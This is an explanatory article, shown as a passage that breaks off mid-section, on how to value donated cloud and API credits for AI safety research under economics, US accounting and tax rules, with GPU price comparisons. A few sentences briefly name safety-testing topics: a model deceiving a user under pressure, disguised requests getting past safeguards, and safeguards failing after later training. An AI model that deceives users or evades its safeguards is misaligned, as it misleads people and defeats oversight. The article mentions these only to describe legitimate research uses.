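# Valuing donated cloud credits for AI safety research: list price, provider's cost or value to the recipient

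## What a donated cloud credit is and which values can be put on it

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers in their data centres over the internet and charge customers for what they use. A cloud credit is a balance that a customer can spend only on one provider's computing services, usually before a set date. Providers give credits to start-ups, universities, charities and people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or aims their makers did not intend. In July 2025, for example, the UK government announced in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* an offer of up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud division to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. Some AI developers give similar credits for the use of their models.

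A donated cloud credit is an in-kind gift, meaning a gift of goods, services or the use of something instead of money. A gift of a million dollars in cash costs the giver the same amount that the recipient gains, but a million dollars of credit has no single value. The provider may give up much less than a million to honour it, the recipient might have done just as well with a smaller sum in cash, and a rival might sell the same computing for less. Anyone who enters the gift in a charity's accounts, or adds it to a total of global spending on AI safety, has to pick one number, and the candidates can differ more than tenfold.

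### How a credit works

A credit's face value is the amount stated on it. The recipient opens an account with the provider, registers a payment card and redeems a code. The credit then works like a prepaid balance. Each month, the provider measures the account's computing use, multiplies it by a price and subtracts the result from the credit, until the credit is used up or expires.

The price in that calculation is normally the list price, the provider's published price before any discount. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division) says in its guide for educational organizations that credit covers whatever remains of a bill after the account's volume and contract discounts. A university with a negotiated rate therefore gets more computing from the same face value than a small nonprofit with no such contract, which uses its credit at list price.

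Donated cloud credit does not cover everything on the bill. Under AWS's terms, last revised in December 2024, promotional credit cannot pay for most of the company's premium support plans, for software from outside sellers on its marketplace or for sales taxes. It also cannot pay the upfront fees on Savings Plans and Reserved Instances, which give customers a lower rate for committing to future use. So a project that runs on donated credit usually needs some cash as well.

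The holder cannot turn the credit into cash. AWS forbids selling, renting or transferring credits, and voids any that are sold. Linked accounts within one organization may share a balance, but an outside research group may not receive it. AWS may also cancel a credit at any time. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* similarly forbid the holder to sell, barter or transfer a research credit, or to use it for commercial purposes.

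Both companies add that the credit has no cash value or no commercial value. This clause limits what the holder may do with the balance and protects the company from demands for a refund. It is poor evidence of what the computing is worth, because the same companies sell that computing to other customers.

Expiry dates widen the gap between a credit's face value and its value to the recipient. Google's research credits expire 365 days after redemption, and AWS's expire after a year. A team that spends four months hiring an engineer or cleaning a dataset has used a third of that time before its first experiment. In its answers to researchers' questions, AWS says that any unused credit is lost and that it grants no automatic extension, because each award comes out of that year's budget. If a researcher leaves machines running after the credit ends, AWS charges the card on the account and gives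 no refund.

Providers have commercial reasons to offer credits. The UK government's *Glossary* of cloud terms classifies credits as a form of discounting that encourages customers to switch cloud providers or use an additional one.

### Credits for machines and credits for model calls

Safety researchers receive two main kinds of credit. The first pays for rented machines, on which the researcher chooses the software, loads a model and controls everything that happens. For AI work, the important part of the machine is the GPU, a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours.

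An API credit pays for calls to a model that the developer runs on its own machines. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send text to the model and receive an answer. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the list price of that model, one of the strongest on public sale, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a researcher wants to put 10,000 test questions to it, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The 10 million input tokens cost $80 and the 5 million output tokens cost $200, so the run uses $280 of the credit. At the preceding version's prices of $10 and $50, the same run would have cost $350. The amount of research that a credit of fixed face value pays for therefore depends on the developer's current prices.

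API credits suit work on how a model behaves. A researcher can test whether it gives dangerous instructions, whether it deceives a user under pressure, or whether a disguised request gets past its safeguards. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a study of what outside researchers need from AI developers, found that sampling a model's answers is enough for many current evaluations, though researchers also wanted to study how a system functions as well as how it behaves.

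That deeper work generally requires rented machines. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model produce its answers. To do this, they need to record and alter the model's internal activity, which a standard API does not expose, so they download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that define it, and run it on a GPU. This has become more useful as open models have improved. The Foresight Institute's *Local Compute*, a 2026 call for proposals, argues that researchers no longer need to rely on closed models. It adds that most projects rent their computing and that prices are rising.

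Some credits fall between the two kinds. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credit for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (further training an existing model on new examples). The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites projects such as tests of whether a model's safeguards survive later training, and studies of why training on one narrow bad habit sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. An ordinary API credit might not cover such experiments, and a researcher using rented machines would have to manage the training hardware.

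The sums vary a good deal. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 of API credit, which can be used on any of the company's public models for 12 months and cannot be renewed. Anthropic runs a comparable programme for safety and alignment research, also without access to unreleased models. MATS, a nonprofit that trains new safety researchers, allows fellows on its technical tracks a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. A thousand dollars pays for a few evaluation runs of the size above, but would last less than a week for a technical fellow spending the full MATS budget.

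### Three questions about one gift

People who ask what a credit is worth may want to know any of three things:

- What did the donor give up?
- What did the recipient gain?
- What would the same computing cost to buy?

Economists faced this problem before cloud computing, when they tried to value food stamps, public housing and state medical insurance. In *Approaches to Measuring and Valuing In-Kind Subsidies*, Smeeding (1984) distinguished between a benefit's market value, its cost to the government and its value to the recipient, and argued that no single measure serves every purpose. Smeeding dealt only with public subsidies but noted that the analysis could extend to private charity. The same analysis applies to cloud credits with small changes.

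The donor's cost is the marginal cost of honouring the credit, which arises only if someone redeems it. If the provider's machines would otherwise stand idle, that is little more than the expense of running them. If the machines are full, the provider loses a sale to a paying customer.

The recipient's gain is measured by cash-equivalent value, the sum of money that would leave the recipient as well off as the credit does. Smeeding argues that this value depends on what the recipient would have chosen to buy with cash. Food stamps are worth as much as cash to a family that would have spent just as much on food anyway, since the stamps free an equal sum for other things, but they are worth less to a family that would rather have spent part of the money on rent. Similarly, a research group that had already set aside cash for GPU time can move that cash to salaries when the credit arrives, while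 a group with no such plans receives computing it might never have chosen to buy.

The market price of donated computing is what a buyer of similar size would pay for equivalent computing, from this provider or another. It leaves aside the particular circumstances of the provider and the recipient. List price is a good estimate of it only if buyers of that size pay list price.

The three values need not fall in a fixed order. Smeeding cited evidence that American public housing cost the government more than the homes were worth on the private market. Medicare, the state insurance scheme for older people, seemed to cost the government less than its market value, because the government avoided the selling costs that private insurers bear. The only regularity Smeeding proposed is that cash-equivalent value is generally no higher than market value, since a recipient with that much cash could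 have bought the goods.

The recipient's side is also the hardest to measure. To find the cash-equivalent value, an analyst has to know what the recipient would have bought without the gift, which nobody observes. *Health Care* (1988), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed the Census Bureau's attempts to put money values on noncash benefits. It found substantial conceptual and methodological problems in both the market-value and the recipient-value approach, especially for medical care. Computing is easier to value in one respect, because providers publish prices and meter every hour of use, but those records don't show what a nonprofit would have done with cash instead.

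Charities often publish a single figure for donated credits. MATS's *Financial Transparency* sensibly lists computing credits separately from cash and gives an estimated value of $100,000 for an award from Google in November 2025. A reader who wants to add the award to other spending still needs to know whether that estimate is the list price, Google's cost or the value to MATS.

### Neglectedness

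The choice of value matters partly because donors use spending totals to decide where to give next. An extra dollar is usually expected to achieve more on a neglected problem, meaning one that receives few resources. Returns diminish because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities and leave harder ones for those who come later. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers with social impact, gives the rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder. This treats progress as growing with the logarithm of total resources, so the effect of one more dollar is proportional to one divided by the total. Very small fields may see increasing returns for a while, however, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for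 comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* cautions that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons.

The total at the bottom of that fraction depends on how analysts value in-kind gifts. Suppose a field spends $10 million a year in cash and also receives credits with a face value of $10 million. At face value, the total is $20 million. If an analyst values the credits at a tenth of their face value, the total falls to $11 million and an extra dollar appears to achieve about 1.8 times as much, even though nothing in the field itself has changed.

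Similar computing can be counted differently depending on how a researcher gets it. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, ran a call for proposals that closed in April 2025 and included small, quick grants for API credits. If a researcher buys model calls with such a grant, an analyst adds the price paid to the cash total. If the developer provides the same calls free, the analyst adds an in-kind gift at face value, or nothing if the tally covers only cash. *Compute Cluster*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes how the research nonprofit gives away time on its own cluster of 256 GPUs. Such time may have no face value, so the analyst has to supply a price or count what the charity spent on the cluster.

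### A worked case

The following example and its numbers are fictional. A small nonprofit that does interpretability research receives a credit from a cloud provider and uses it to rent GPUs.

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Face value of the credit | $1,000,000 |
| Time until the credit expires | 12 months |
| Provider's list price | $4.00 per GPU-hour |
| Computing the credit covers at list price | 250,000 GPU-hours |
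| Price of equivalent computing elsewhere | $2.50 per GPU-hour |
| Computing the nonprofit uses before expiry | 150,000 GPU-hours |

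## Recording the credit at fair value under US accounting rules

A US charity that publishes audited accounts normally prepares them under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The independent Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes these rules and publishes them in the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). The two parts most relevant to a donated cloud credit are ASC 958-605, which covers gifts to not-for-profit organizations, and ASC 820, which defines fair value, the price at which recipients record those gifts.

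An accountant recording a donated cloud credit has to decide what kind of gift it is, when to record it and at what price. For the nonprofit in the worked case, which has a $1,000,000 credit, reasonable answers lead to recording $625,000 or $375,000, and one classification could lead to recording nothing.

### What kind of gift it is

*The Most Critical Challenges in Not for Profit Accounting Today* (2024), from North Carolina's association of accountants (NCACPA), gives FASB's definition of a contribution as an unconditional transfer of cash or other assets that the giver makes voluntarily and without receiving anything in exchange. Unconditional promises to give also count.

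When the donor is a company, the accountant needs to check whether it is receiving something in exchange. If a provider gives credit to a research group that agrees to test a new chip and report the results, for example, part of the deal is a purchase of the group's work. The accounting firm PwC cites ASC 958-605-55-6, under which one transaction can be partly an exchange and partly a contribution. In its example, the owner of a house worth $150,000 sells it to a charity for $50,000, so the charity receives a contribution of $100,000. Similarly, if the nonprofit in the worked case had paid $100,000 for its credit, its accountant would subtract that sum from the fair value of the computing and record only the rest as a gift.

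FASB separates financial assets, such as cash, from nonfinancial ones, which include land, buildings, the use of facilities or utilities, supplies, intangible assets and services. A credit is stated in dollars, but the holder can exchange it only for computing, so it is a nonfinancial gift. Three of the nonfinancial categories listed could fit it.

| Treatment of the credit | Closest familiar gift | Effect on the accounts |
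|---|---|---|
| Use of a facility or utility | Free electricity or office space | Income at fair value, with timing that depends on the donor's right to cancel |
| Intangible asset | Software licences | Income at fair value, normally on receipt |
| Service | Legal advice | Income only if the service passes one of two tests |

A charity that treats the credit as a donated service might not record it at all, even though the provider meters every hour and publishes a price for it. According to *Implementing Accounting Standards Update 2020-07*, by the accounting firm Sikich, a charity records a donated service only if it meets at least one of two criteria. Either the service creates or improves a nonfinancial asset, most commonly land or a building, or it requires specialized skills, comes from individuals who have those skills, and is something the charity would typically need to buy. A lawyer's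 free advice easily meets the second criterion. An hour on a rented GPU is harder to fit, and an accountant who read the criteria strictly might exclude it, because skilled people maintain the data centre but no individual performs the work for the charity.

A utility is a better comparison. Like electricity, computing comes from equipment that the donor owns, the recipient uses it up as it arrives, and a meter records the quantity. PwC treats free utilities and free space as donated noncash assets, so a charity records them without applying the tests for services. The same reasoning works for API credits, which the developer meters by the token. A software licence is a closer match where the donor grants a right to use a product for a fixed term without metering its use.

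### When to record it

Two of PwC's examples show how much the donor's right to cancel affects the accounting. In one, a power company gives a foundation free electricity each month but can stop at any time. In May, the foundation uses electricity that would normally cost $400, so it records $400 of income and $400 of expense for that month. It does the same for each later month in which the gift continues, but records nothing in advance because the company has made no firm promise to keep giving.

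In PwC's other example, a local business promises a charity 10,000 square feet of office space, rent free, for five years, and cannot withdraw the promise. Comparable space rents for $15 per square foot, so the gift is worth $150,000 a year, or $750,000 in total. The accountant reduces this total to a fair value of $715,000 because most of the benefit lies in the future and the business might fail to deliver. The charity records the $715,000 as income on the first day.

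The other entries follow from that figure. The charity records a receivable, an amount owed to it, of $750,000 less a discount of $35,000. Each year it records the cost of the space it occupies and adds back part of the discount as more income. It classes the original gift as restricted because it cannot use the fifth year's space before the fifth year, and it removes the restriction from part of the gift as time passes.

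ASC 958-605-55-24, the paragraph behind this example, also bars the charity from recording more for the use of a building than the building was worth when the donor made the promise. The same limit could matter when a provider lends a nonprofit a particular set of machines for several years. If the market rent over those years exceeded the machines' value, the nonprofit would record only that value.

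Like the office space, a cloud credit comes as a stated amount for a stated period. But AWS's terms let the company cancel a promotional credit at any time, which makes its credits more like the electricity. Under terms like these, recording the credit as the charity uses it seems the better reading, because the provider has not yet delivered the computing and can withdraw whatever the charity has not used. An accountant could object that a balance already in the account is more than a promise, since the charity can start spending it at once. If a provider signed an agreement giving up the right to cancel, the charity would have good reason to record the whole gift on receipt.

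In the worked case, the nonprofit uses 150,000 of the 250,000 GPU-hours that its credit covers. The market price is $2.50 per GPU-hour. If the nonprofit records the credit as it uses it, it enters 150,000 × $2.50 = $375,000 over the year as both income and expense, an average of $31,250 a month. If it records the whole credit on receipt, it enters 250,000 × $2.50 = $625,000 of income. It would then enter $375,000 of expense over the year and write off the remaining $250,000 when the credit expired.

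Both methods leave the charity with the same net assets at the end, because a later write-off cancels the extra income that one of them records, but their annual reports can be very different. Suppose the charity receives the credit on October 1 and has used 30,000 hours when it closes its books on December 31. If it records the computing as it is used, it reports $75,000 of donated income in the first year and $300,000 in the second. If it records the whole gift at once, it reports $625,000 in the first year and a loss in the second. In that case, a reader who saw only the first year's accounts could overestimate by two-thirds the computing that the project eventually used.

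### At what price

ASC 820 defines fair value as the price a seller would receive for an asset in an orderly transaction between market participants on the measurement date. An orderly transaction excludes a forced sale, such as a bankrupt company's liquidation of its inventory. The accountant has to consider typical market participants, regardless of the charity's own plans, so a nonprofit that would never have bought GPU time still records the donated hours at the market price. The UK rule for donated services depends instead on what the charity itself would have paid.

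The measurement date matters because computing prices change. A charity that records the whole gift at once uses the price on the day of receipt, while one that records it monthly uses each month's price. If the market price in the worked case fell from $2.50 to $2.00 halfway through the year, and the nonprofit used 75,000 hours in each half, the total recorded as used under monthly recording would drop from $375,000 to $337,500.

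Under ASC 958-605-30-11, as PwC sets out, a charity valuing a gift in kind should consider its quality and quantity, and any discount it would have received had it bought the same goods. The rule expressly includes quantity discounts. This weighs heavily against using a credit's face value, which is based on the list price. The nonprofit in the worked case received enough credit for 250,000 hours of GPU time, and a customer buying that many hours may well be able to negotiate a discount.

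PwC's examples follow the same principle. The foundation values its electricity at the rate the company charges consumers with similar needs. Another charity records donated software licences at $123,250 after finding out what organizations of similar size and complexity pay. Neither recipient simply uses the seller's highest advertised price. List price would be right for a cloud credit only if organizations like the recipient usually paid it, which may be true of a small group that uses a few hundred dollars of API calls.

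The rule's reference to quality is also useful because GPU-hours differ. An hour on a machine that the provider can reclaim at short notice is worth less than an hour on a guaranteed machine, and chips of different generations do different amounts of work. An accountant who finds a low price elsewhere has to check that it buys equivalent computing before using it to value the gift.

The accountant must also decide which market to use. Under GAAP, this is the principal market for the asset or, if there is none, the most advantageous one. The accountant could treat all GPU rental as one market and use the price of $2.50 from other providers. If the donor's service had features that rivals could not match, the accountant might instead start from the donor's own price and subtract the discount that a customer of this size would get. The rules allow either choice, but the accountant should be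 able to defend it with quotations or actual sales.

| Method in the worked case | GPU-hours | Price per hour | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole credit at list price | 250,000 | $4.00 | $1,000,000 |
| Whole credit at market price | 250,000 | $2.50 | $625,000 |
| Hours used at list price | 150,000 | $4.00 | $600,000 |
| Hours used at market price | 150,000 | $2.50 | $375,000 |

The provider's monthly bills would show the $600,000 because they use list price. A bookkeeper who copied that figure into the accounts would count the hours correctly but value them at the wrong price.

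Cloud providers forbid customers to sell credits, but under GAAP a donor's ban on resale does not by itself reduce the credits' fair value. The accounting firm Deloitte explains in *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities’ Presentation* that fair value depends on the market, not on who holds the asset, so a restriction that a donor places on a nonprofit doesn't change the measurement. The nonprofit can look at what buyers pay for GPU time, even though it may not sell its own. The clause in AWS's terms that its credits have no cash value therefore doesn't force the nonprofit to record them at zero.

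An expiry date is different, because it would bind anyone who held the credit. A typical buyer would pay less for 250,000 hours that expire after a year than for the same hours with no deadline. An accountant who records the whole gift on receipt could therefore reasonably value it somewhat below $625,000. Recording the hours as the charity uses them avoids the problem, because each hour enters the accounts only after the charity has benefited from it.

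### What the charity must disclose

In September 2020 FASB issued an amendment, ASU 2020-07, in response to complaints that readers could not tell how charities valued noncash gifts or what they did with them. Until then, the only gifts with disclosure rules of their own were donated services. The amendment applies to financial years beginning after June 15, 2021. Charities must now show nonfinancial gifts on a separate line from cash and break the total down by category. According to Deloitte, they must also give the following for each category:

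- whether they sold the gifts or used them, and any policy they have on selling
- the programmes or other activities in which they used the gifts
- any restrictions that the donor imposed
- the valuation technique and the inputs, such as the price per unit
- the market behind the price, if the donor has barred the charity from selling or using the gift there.

The amendment did not change the measurement rules. Two charities with identical credits can still reach different figures, but a reader can now see why. FASB's model note covers a building, vehicles, household goods, food, medical supplies, medicines, clothing and legal services. It has no entry for computing, and FASB states that the note omits some categories, including intangible assets. FASB also warns that the note's valuation wording is not guidance on how to value anything.

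The nonprofit in the worked case could easily adapt the model. Its note might state that it received donated computing worth $375,000, used all of it for interpretability research and sold none, and that the provider prohibits resale. The note would also explain that the nonprofit valued 150,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, the price at which organizations of similar size rent equivalent machines. A reader who preferred list price could then use the number of hours to recalculate the gift's value. A similar note would also clarify the basis for the $100,000 estimate that MATS published for its award from Google.

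Charities may present this information in a table, a narrative or both. The separate line can also have a plainer name, such as "Contributions in Kind" or "Donated Goods and Services", according to Nonprofit Accounting Basics, a reference site for charity bookkeepers. An analyst searching accounts for donated computing therefore has to try several terms, and may find it under a heading as broad as "services".

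### Tax returns and fundraising totals

The same charity may report a lower total to the tax authorities. Most larger tax-exempt organizations in the US file Form 990, an annual return that is open to the public. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) generally let a charity report contributions as it does under ASC 958, except that it may not include the value of donated services or of the donated use of materials, equipment or facilities.

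Two examples in the instructions resemble a cloud credit. In the first, a hotel gives a disaster relief charity 100 certificates for the use of its rooms, and the charity uses them to house people in an emergency. The charity does not include the certificates in its contributions, because the hotel has donated a service and the use of its facilities. In the second, a separate organization buys the certificates from the hotel and gives them to the charity. The charity reports their fair market value, even though it receives the same rooms.

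A credit from a cloud provider resembles the certificates that come straight from the hotel. The IRS classes the hotel's gift as services and the use of facilities, even though a certificate is a right that the charity holds and, in the example, could auction. The argument that a cloud credit is intangible property therefore looks weak when its holder cannot sell it. If the credit did count as property, it would go back on the return, because the IRS tells charities in *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* to report in-kind gifts of property, though not of services. Charities may value gifts of property by any reasonable method.

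*What Nonprofits Need to Know About In-Kind Contributions* (2022), a guide from the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, explains that a charity leaves donated services and facilities out of both income and expenses on its Form 990, then enters the difference in the form's reconciliation with its audited accounts. If the nonprofit in the worked case also received $2 million in cash, its GAAP accounts would correctly show contributions of $2,375,000, and its Form 990 would correctly show $2,000,000.

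An analyst who estimated spending across AI safety by adding up the contributions on charities' Form 990 returns would miss most credits that came directly from providers. To include them, the analyst would have to check the reconciliation or read the audited accounts. The IRS notes that some members of the public rely on Form 990 as their main or only source about an organization.

Universities often also keep a fundraising total, which their fundraising staff use to measure a year or a campaign. In January 2026, Diane Pierce of Cornell University asked an online forum for fundraising staff about counting cloud credits in this total (*Donations of cloud credits*, Pierce 2026). Pierce described a recent agreement for $70,000 in cash and $20,000 in cloud credits. Pierce had always understood that the credits could not be counted because they work only on the giver's own platform, but colleagues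 who dealt with companies and foundations wanted to revisit the point as such agreements became more common.

John Taylor, a consultant to university fundraisers, replied that Pierce was right. He thought a credit lets the university use something without owning it, much as a donated software licence did when programs ran on a university's own mainframe. Under this approach, the agreement adds $70,000 to Cornell's fundraising total.

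Taylor's answer describes a convention for counting gifts, and GAAP gives a different result. A charity that follows PwC's example records donated software licences as income, at the price similar organizations pay. The university's accountants could therefore record the credits at fair value while its fundraisers leave them out of the campaign total. Leaving them out is sensible, because a total that mixes cash with computing can make a university appear to have more money to spend than it does, but it doesn't show that the credits are worth nothing.

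### How fair value went wrong with donated drugs

Charities that ship donated medicines abroad have fought over the same accounting rules, and the gaps between their possible prices are much larger. Drug companies often give medicines on the condition that nobody distributes them in the United States, which protects the companies' sales there. The charity then has to choose whether to value the medicines at the high American price or the much lower price in international markets.

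In March 2018 Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, ordered three large charities, Food For The Poor, Catholic Medical Mission Board (CMMB) and MAP International, to stop using fundraising claims he considered deceptive. The NonProfit Times' *Charities Get Cease And Desist From California AG* puts their combined reported revenue at almost $2 billion, much of it in noncash gifts, and the proposed penalties at more than $1.65 million. California requires charities that raise money in the state to follow GAAP, so the choice of price for valuing noncash gifts became a legal question.

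The Catholic magazine America reported the attorney general's finding that Food For The Poor had valued one donation of simvastatin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, at $924,671, when it was worth less than $5,000 at international prices. In 2013 the charity valued a gift of two other medicines at $553,627, while the attorney general valued it at less than $46,000.

The inflated values mattered because of how charities advertise their efficiency. Food For The Poor told donors that over 95 percent of all donations went to its programmes, and less than 5 percent to fundraising and administration. But it paid those overheads entirely from cash, and in recent years only about two-thirds of its cash donations had gone to direct aid. Every extra dollar of value assigned to the donated medicines raised both its reported income and its reported programme spending, which made the overheads look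 smaller as a share of spending.

A cloud credit can distort the same ratio, though less dramatically. Suppose the nonprofit in the worked case spends $1,000,000 in cash, including $250,000 on administration and fundraising. These overheads are 25 percent of its cash spending. They fall to 18 percent of total spending if the nonprofit adds $375,000 of donated computing, and to 16 percent if it values the same computing at its list price of $600,000. The 25 percent is the relevant figure for a donor who wants to know where a cash gift will go.

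The attorney general argued that the American price was irrelevant because the charity had no access to the American market. The drug companies had barred the medicines from the United States, so the charity could never have sold or used them there. The charities replied that they had followed standard industry practice and that independent auditors had approved their accounts every year. CMMB called the matter a difference of opinion over how to value pharmaceuticals.

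Outside accountants saw some room for judgment. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told The NonProfit Times that gifts in kind were a grey area in which charities had pushed the limits, mostly without challenge. Bob Mims, a former chairman of FASB's advisory committee on not-for-profits, gave the example of a pill worth $200 in the United States and a nickel overseas. He thought the nickel might be too low, because GAAP also recognizes the service an asset can provide.

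In a related case, the charity Giving Children Hope had set up two subsidiaries that bought drugs from a European wholesaler for $255,000 and then donated them to the parent. The NonProfit Times' *California Governor Vetoes GIK Valuation Legislation* reports that the parent valued the gift at almost $35 million, using American prices. This valuation was harder to defend because the subsidiaries had just bought the same drugs for less than a hundredth of that amount. The charity settled with the attorney general, for $410,000 according to The NonProfit Times' *California AG Continues Targeting Gifts In Kind*.

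Becerra also tried to change the rules through a state bill, AB 1181, which would have required charities to value certain donated goods at prices in the market where the final recipients lived. Bloomberg Law's *California Charity Crackdown Bill Upends Accounting Rules* (2019) described concern among accountants that states would start to override national standards. InterAction, an alliance of aid groups, and more than 40 aid organizations warned Governor Gavin Newsom of the burden on charities. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2019. He agreed that overvaluation was a problem but objected that the requirement would be unique to California and hard to carry out.

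In April 2020, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Urges the Financial Accounting Standards Board* (2020) complained that FASB allowed charities to use American prices for medicines that donors had barred from the American market. This complaint was hard to reconcile with the earlier orders, which had accused the charities of breaking GAAP by using those prices. Five months later, FASB issued ASU 2020-07, which left the measurement rules unchanged. In its model note, a charity holds medicines that donors have restricted to use outside the United States, and uses American wholesale prices to value those that are legal to sell in the United States.

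The charities eventually won in court. According to CMMB, an administrative law judge had already found that its valuations complied with GAAP, and in January 2021 a California trial court ruled that the order and fine against it were unconstitutional. CMMB (2021) reported that the court's final decision in March cancelled its fines and held that its appeals to donors were truthful and protected as free speech under the First Amendment. Food For The Poor's *Judge’s Decision Negates $1 Million Fine* describes a similar victory and an earlier ruling that the charity had valued its donated goods correctly.

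Both charities had an interest in presenting the outcome as a full vindication. Daily Journal's *State’s charity supervision law unconstitutional, judge finds* (2021), an independent report in a legal newspaper, confirms that Judge James Chalfant ruled against the state, but adds that the attorney general may have been right on part of the argument about CMMB. In December 2021 a judge ordered the state to pay more than $600,000 towards two charities' legal fees, according to Daily Journal's *State must pay charities' counsel $600K for unlawful statutes* (2021). The constitutional rulings concerned what a charity may tell its donors, while the earlier administrative findings, which favoured the charities, dealt with the price of the drugs.

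An accountant could therefore follow GAAP and still record a figure far above what the gift would sell for where it is used. This is harder to do with cloud credits, because a research nonprofit in the United States can usually rent from several providers and no donor has barred it from the cheaper market. If it can rent equivalent GPUs for $2.50 an hour, it cannot justify recording $4.00 by pointing to a restriction on the gift. It would need evidence that organizations of its size pay $4.00, and a recent invoice from another provider for $2.50 would be strong evidence that they do not.

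## Correcting the list price for discounts and unused credit

The face value of a donated credit overstates the computing a research group receives if other sellers charge less than the provider's list price, or if the group lets part of the credit expire. One line of arithmetic corrects for both:

computing delivered, at market price = face value × (market price ÷ list price) × utilization rate

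The utilization rate is the share of the face value that the recipient spends before the credit expires. In the worked case, the price ratio of 62.5 percent reduces the value of the $1,000,000 credit to $625,000, and the utilization rate of 60 percent reduces it further to $375,000.

The nonprofit's accountant can get the hours used from the provider's bills and only has to find a price. An outsider valuing the gift on the day of the announcement has to estimate both the hours and the price. Good evidence on prices is easy to find, but evidence on use is scarce.

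### What the same GPU cost in late 2026

Nvidia's H100 chip is useful for comparing prices because most providers rent it. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026), a survey of providers' price pages by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the rates on September 5, 2026. The large clouds quote a price for a machine with eight H100s, so the table shows one-eighth of that price.

| Provider | Terms | Price per H100-hour |
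|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | List price, no commitment | $12.29 |
| Google Cloud | List price, no commitment | $11.06 |
| Google Cloud | One-year commitment | $7.67 |
| Google Cloud | Three-year commitment | $4.86 |
| AWS | List price, no commitment | $6.88 |
| AWS | Three-year commitment | $2.97 |
| CoreWeave (specialist) | Eight-GPU machine, no commitment | $6.16 |
| CoreWeave (specialist) | Eight-GPU machine, interruptible | $2.46 |
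| Lambda (specialist) | Single GPU, no commitment | $3.99 |
| Crusoe (specialist) | No commitment | $3.90 |
| RunPod (specialist) | Single GPU, no commitment | $3.29 |
| Vast.ai (marketplace) | Median offer | $2.00 |

Specialist clouds rent out GPUs and little else. A marketplace lists offers from many independent data centres. Interruptible machines are spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice.

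List prices at the three large clouds differ so much that credits with the same face value buy very different amounts of computing. The next table shows how many H100 hours a $1,000,000 credit would buy at each cloud's list price, and what the same hours would cost from two specialist providers.

| Credit from | H100-hours | Cost at Lambda's single-GPU price | Cost at CoreWeave's eight-GPU price |
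|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 145,000 | $580,000 | $895,000 |
| Google Cloud | 90,000 | $361,000 | $556,000 |
| Microsoft Azure | 81,000 | $325,000 | $501,000 |

Applying one standard discount to every provider's credits would therefore produce large errors. For a gift from an unnamed large cloud, an analyst can use a rough average from the cost-tracking company CloudZero, cited by IntuitionLabs. CloudZero's median H100 price without a commitment was $7.89 at the large clouds and $4.17 at the specialists, or 53 percent as much. The worked case uses 62.5 percent, which assumes a slightly smaller gap.

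### Which discounts a small group can get

The large clouds' discounts in the table go to customers who commit for a year or more. AWS takes 57 percent off its H100 price for a three-year commitment, and Google takes off 31 percent for one year and 56 percent for three. The customer pays for every hour of the term, even when the machine is idle. Google's one-year rate saves money only if the customer uses the machine for more than 69 percent of the year. At either company, a three-year commitment costs as much as 15 to 16 months of continuous use at list price, so a group with a 12-month project would pay less without one. Under US accounting rules, a charity should consider the discounts it would have received as a buyer, and a small group with a one-year project would not have bought on these terms.

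Large customers also negotiate discounts in private. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, examined these deals in its *Cloud services market study* (2023), for which it commissioned a survey of business customers. Of those who had renegotiated a contract, 44 percent reported a price rise on at least some services, and the median rise was 10 percent. Two of the large cloud companies disputed the finding and sent Ofcom records of the discounts they had agreed with customers who promised a minimum spend. They also sent regressions estimating how the discount varied with the size and length of the commitment and whether the customer was renewing. The companies argued that renewing customers did no worse on average.

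Ofcom gave the regressions little weight. Customers bargain over the discount, the spend and the length of the contract together, so it is hard to separate their effects in a regression. Customers who did not renew because they were in a weak position would also be missing from the data on renewals. And the discount in a contract can be larger than the benefit to the customer. One customer told Ofcom that additional services it had to buy could cancel up to 60 percent of its discount.

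Ofcom found that discounts varied widely among customers with similar spending and contract lengths, and thought differences in bargaining power might explain this. The published version of the study omits the percentages, so it does not provide a discount rate for valuing a credit. It does suggest that such deals are rare, since only 6 percent of the customers surveyed had committed to a minimum spend. The newer figures from 2026 cover advertised prices but not private deals.

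A small research group is unlikely to have much bargaining power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 85 percent of academic AI researchers reported no cloud budget. But a group with some cash doesn't need to bargain with a large cloud provider, because it can open an account with a specialist cloud provider and pay the advertised rate, which in September 2026 was roughly $3.30 to $4.00 an hour for a single H100. That is a sensible market price for much of the work that small safety groups do, provided that the cheaper machine would serve the same purpose.

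API credits usually need a smaller price correction. Only the developer of a closed model and its chosen resellers can sell access to it, and a small customer with no contract generally pays the published rate. If the credit pays for an open-weight model that several companies host, the analyst should compare the hosts' prices.

### When a cheaper GPU is not equivalent

Lambda's prices show how much the connections between GPUs matter. Lambda charges $3.99 an hour for a single H100 and $6.16, or 54 percent more, for each H100 in a 16-GPU cluster with dedicated fast links. Customers book these clusters for between two weeks and a year.

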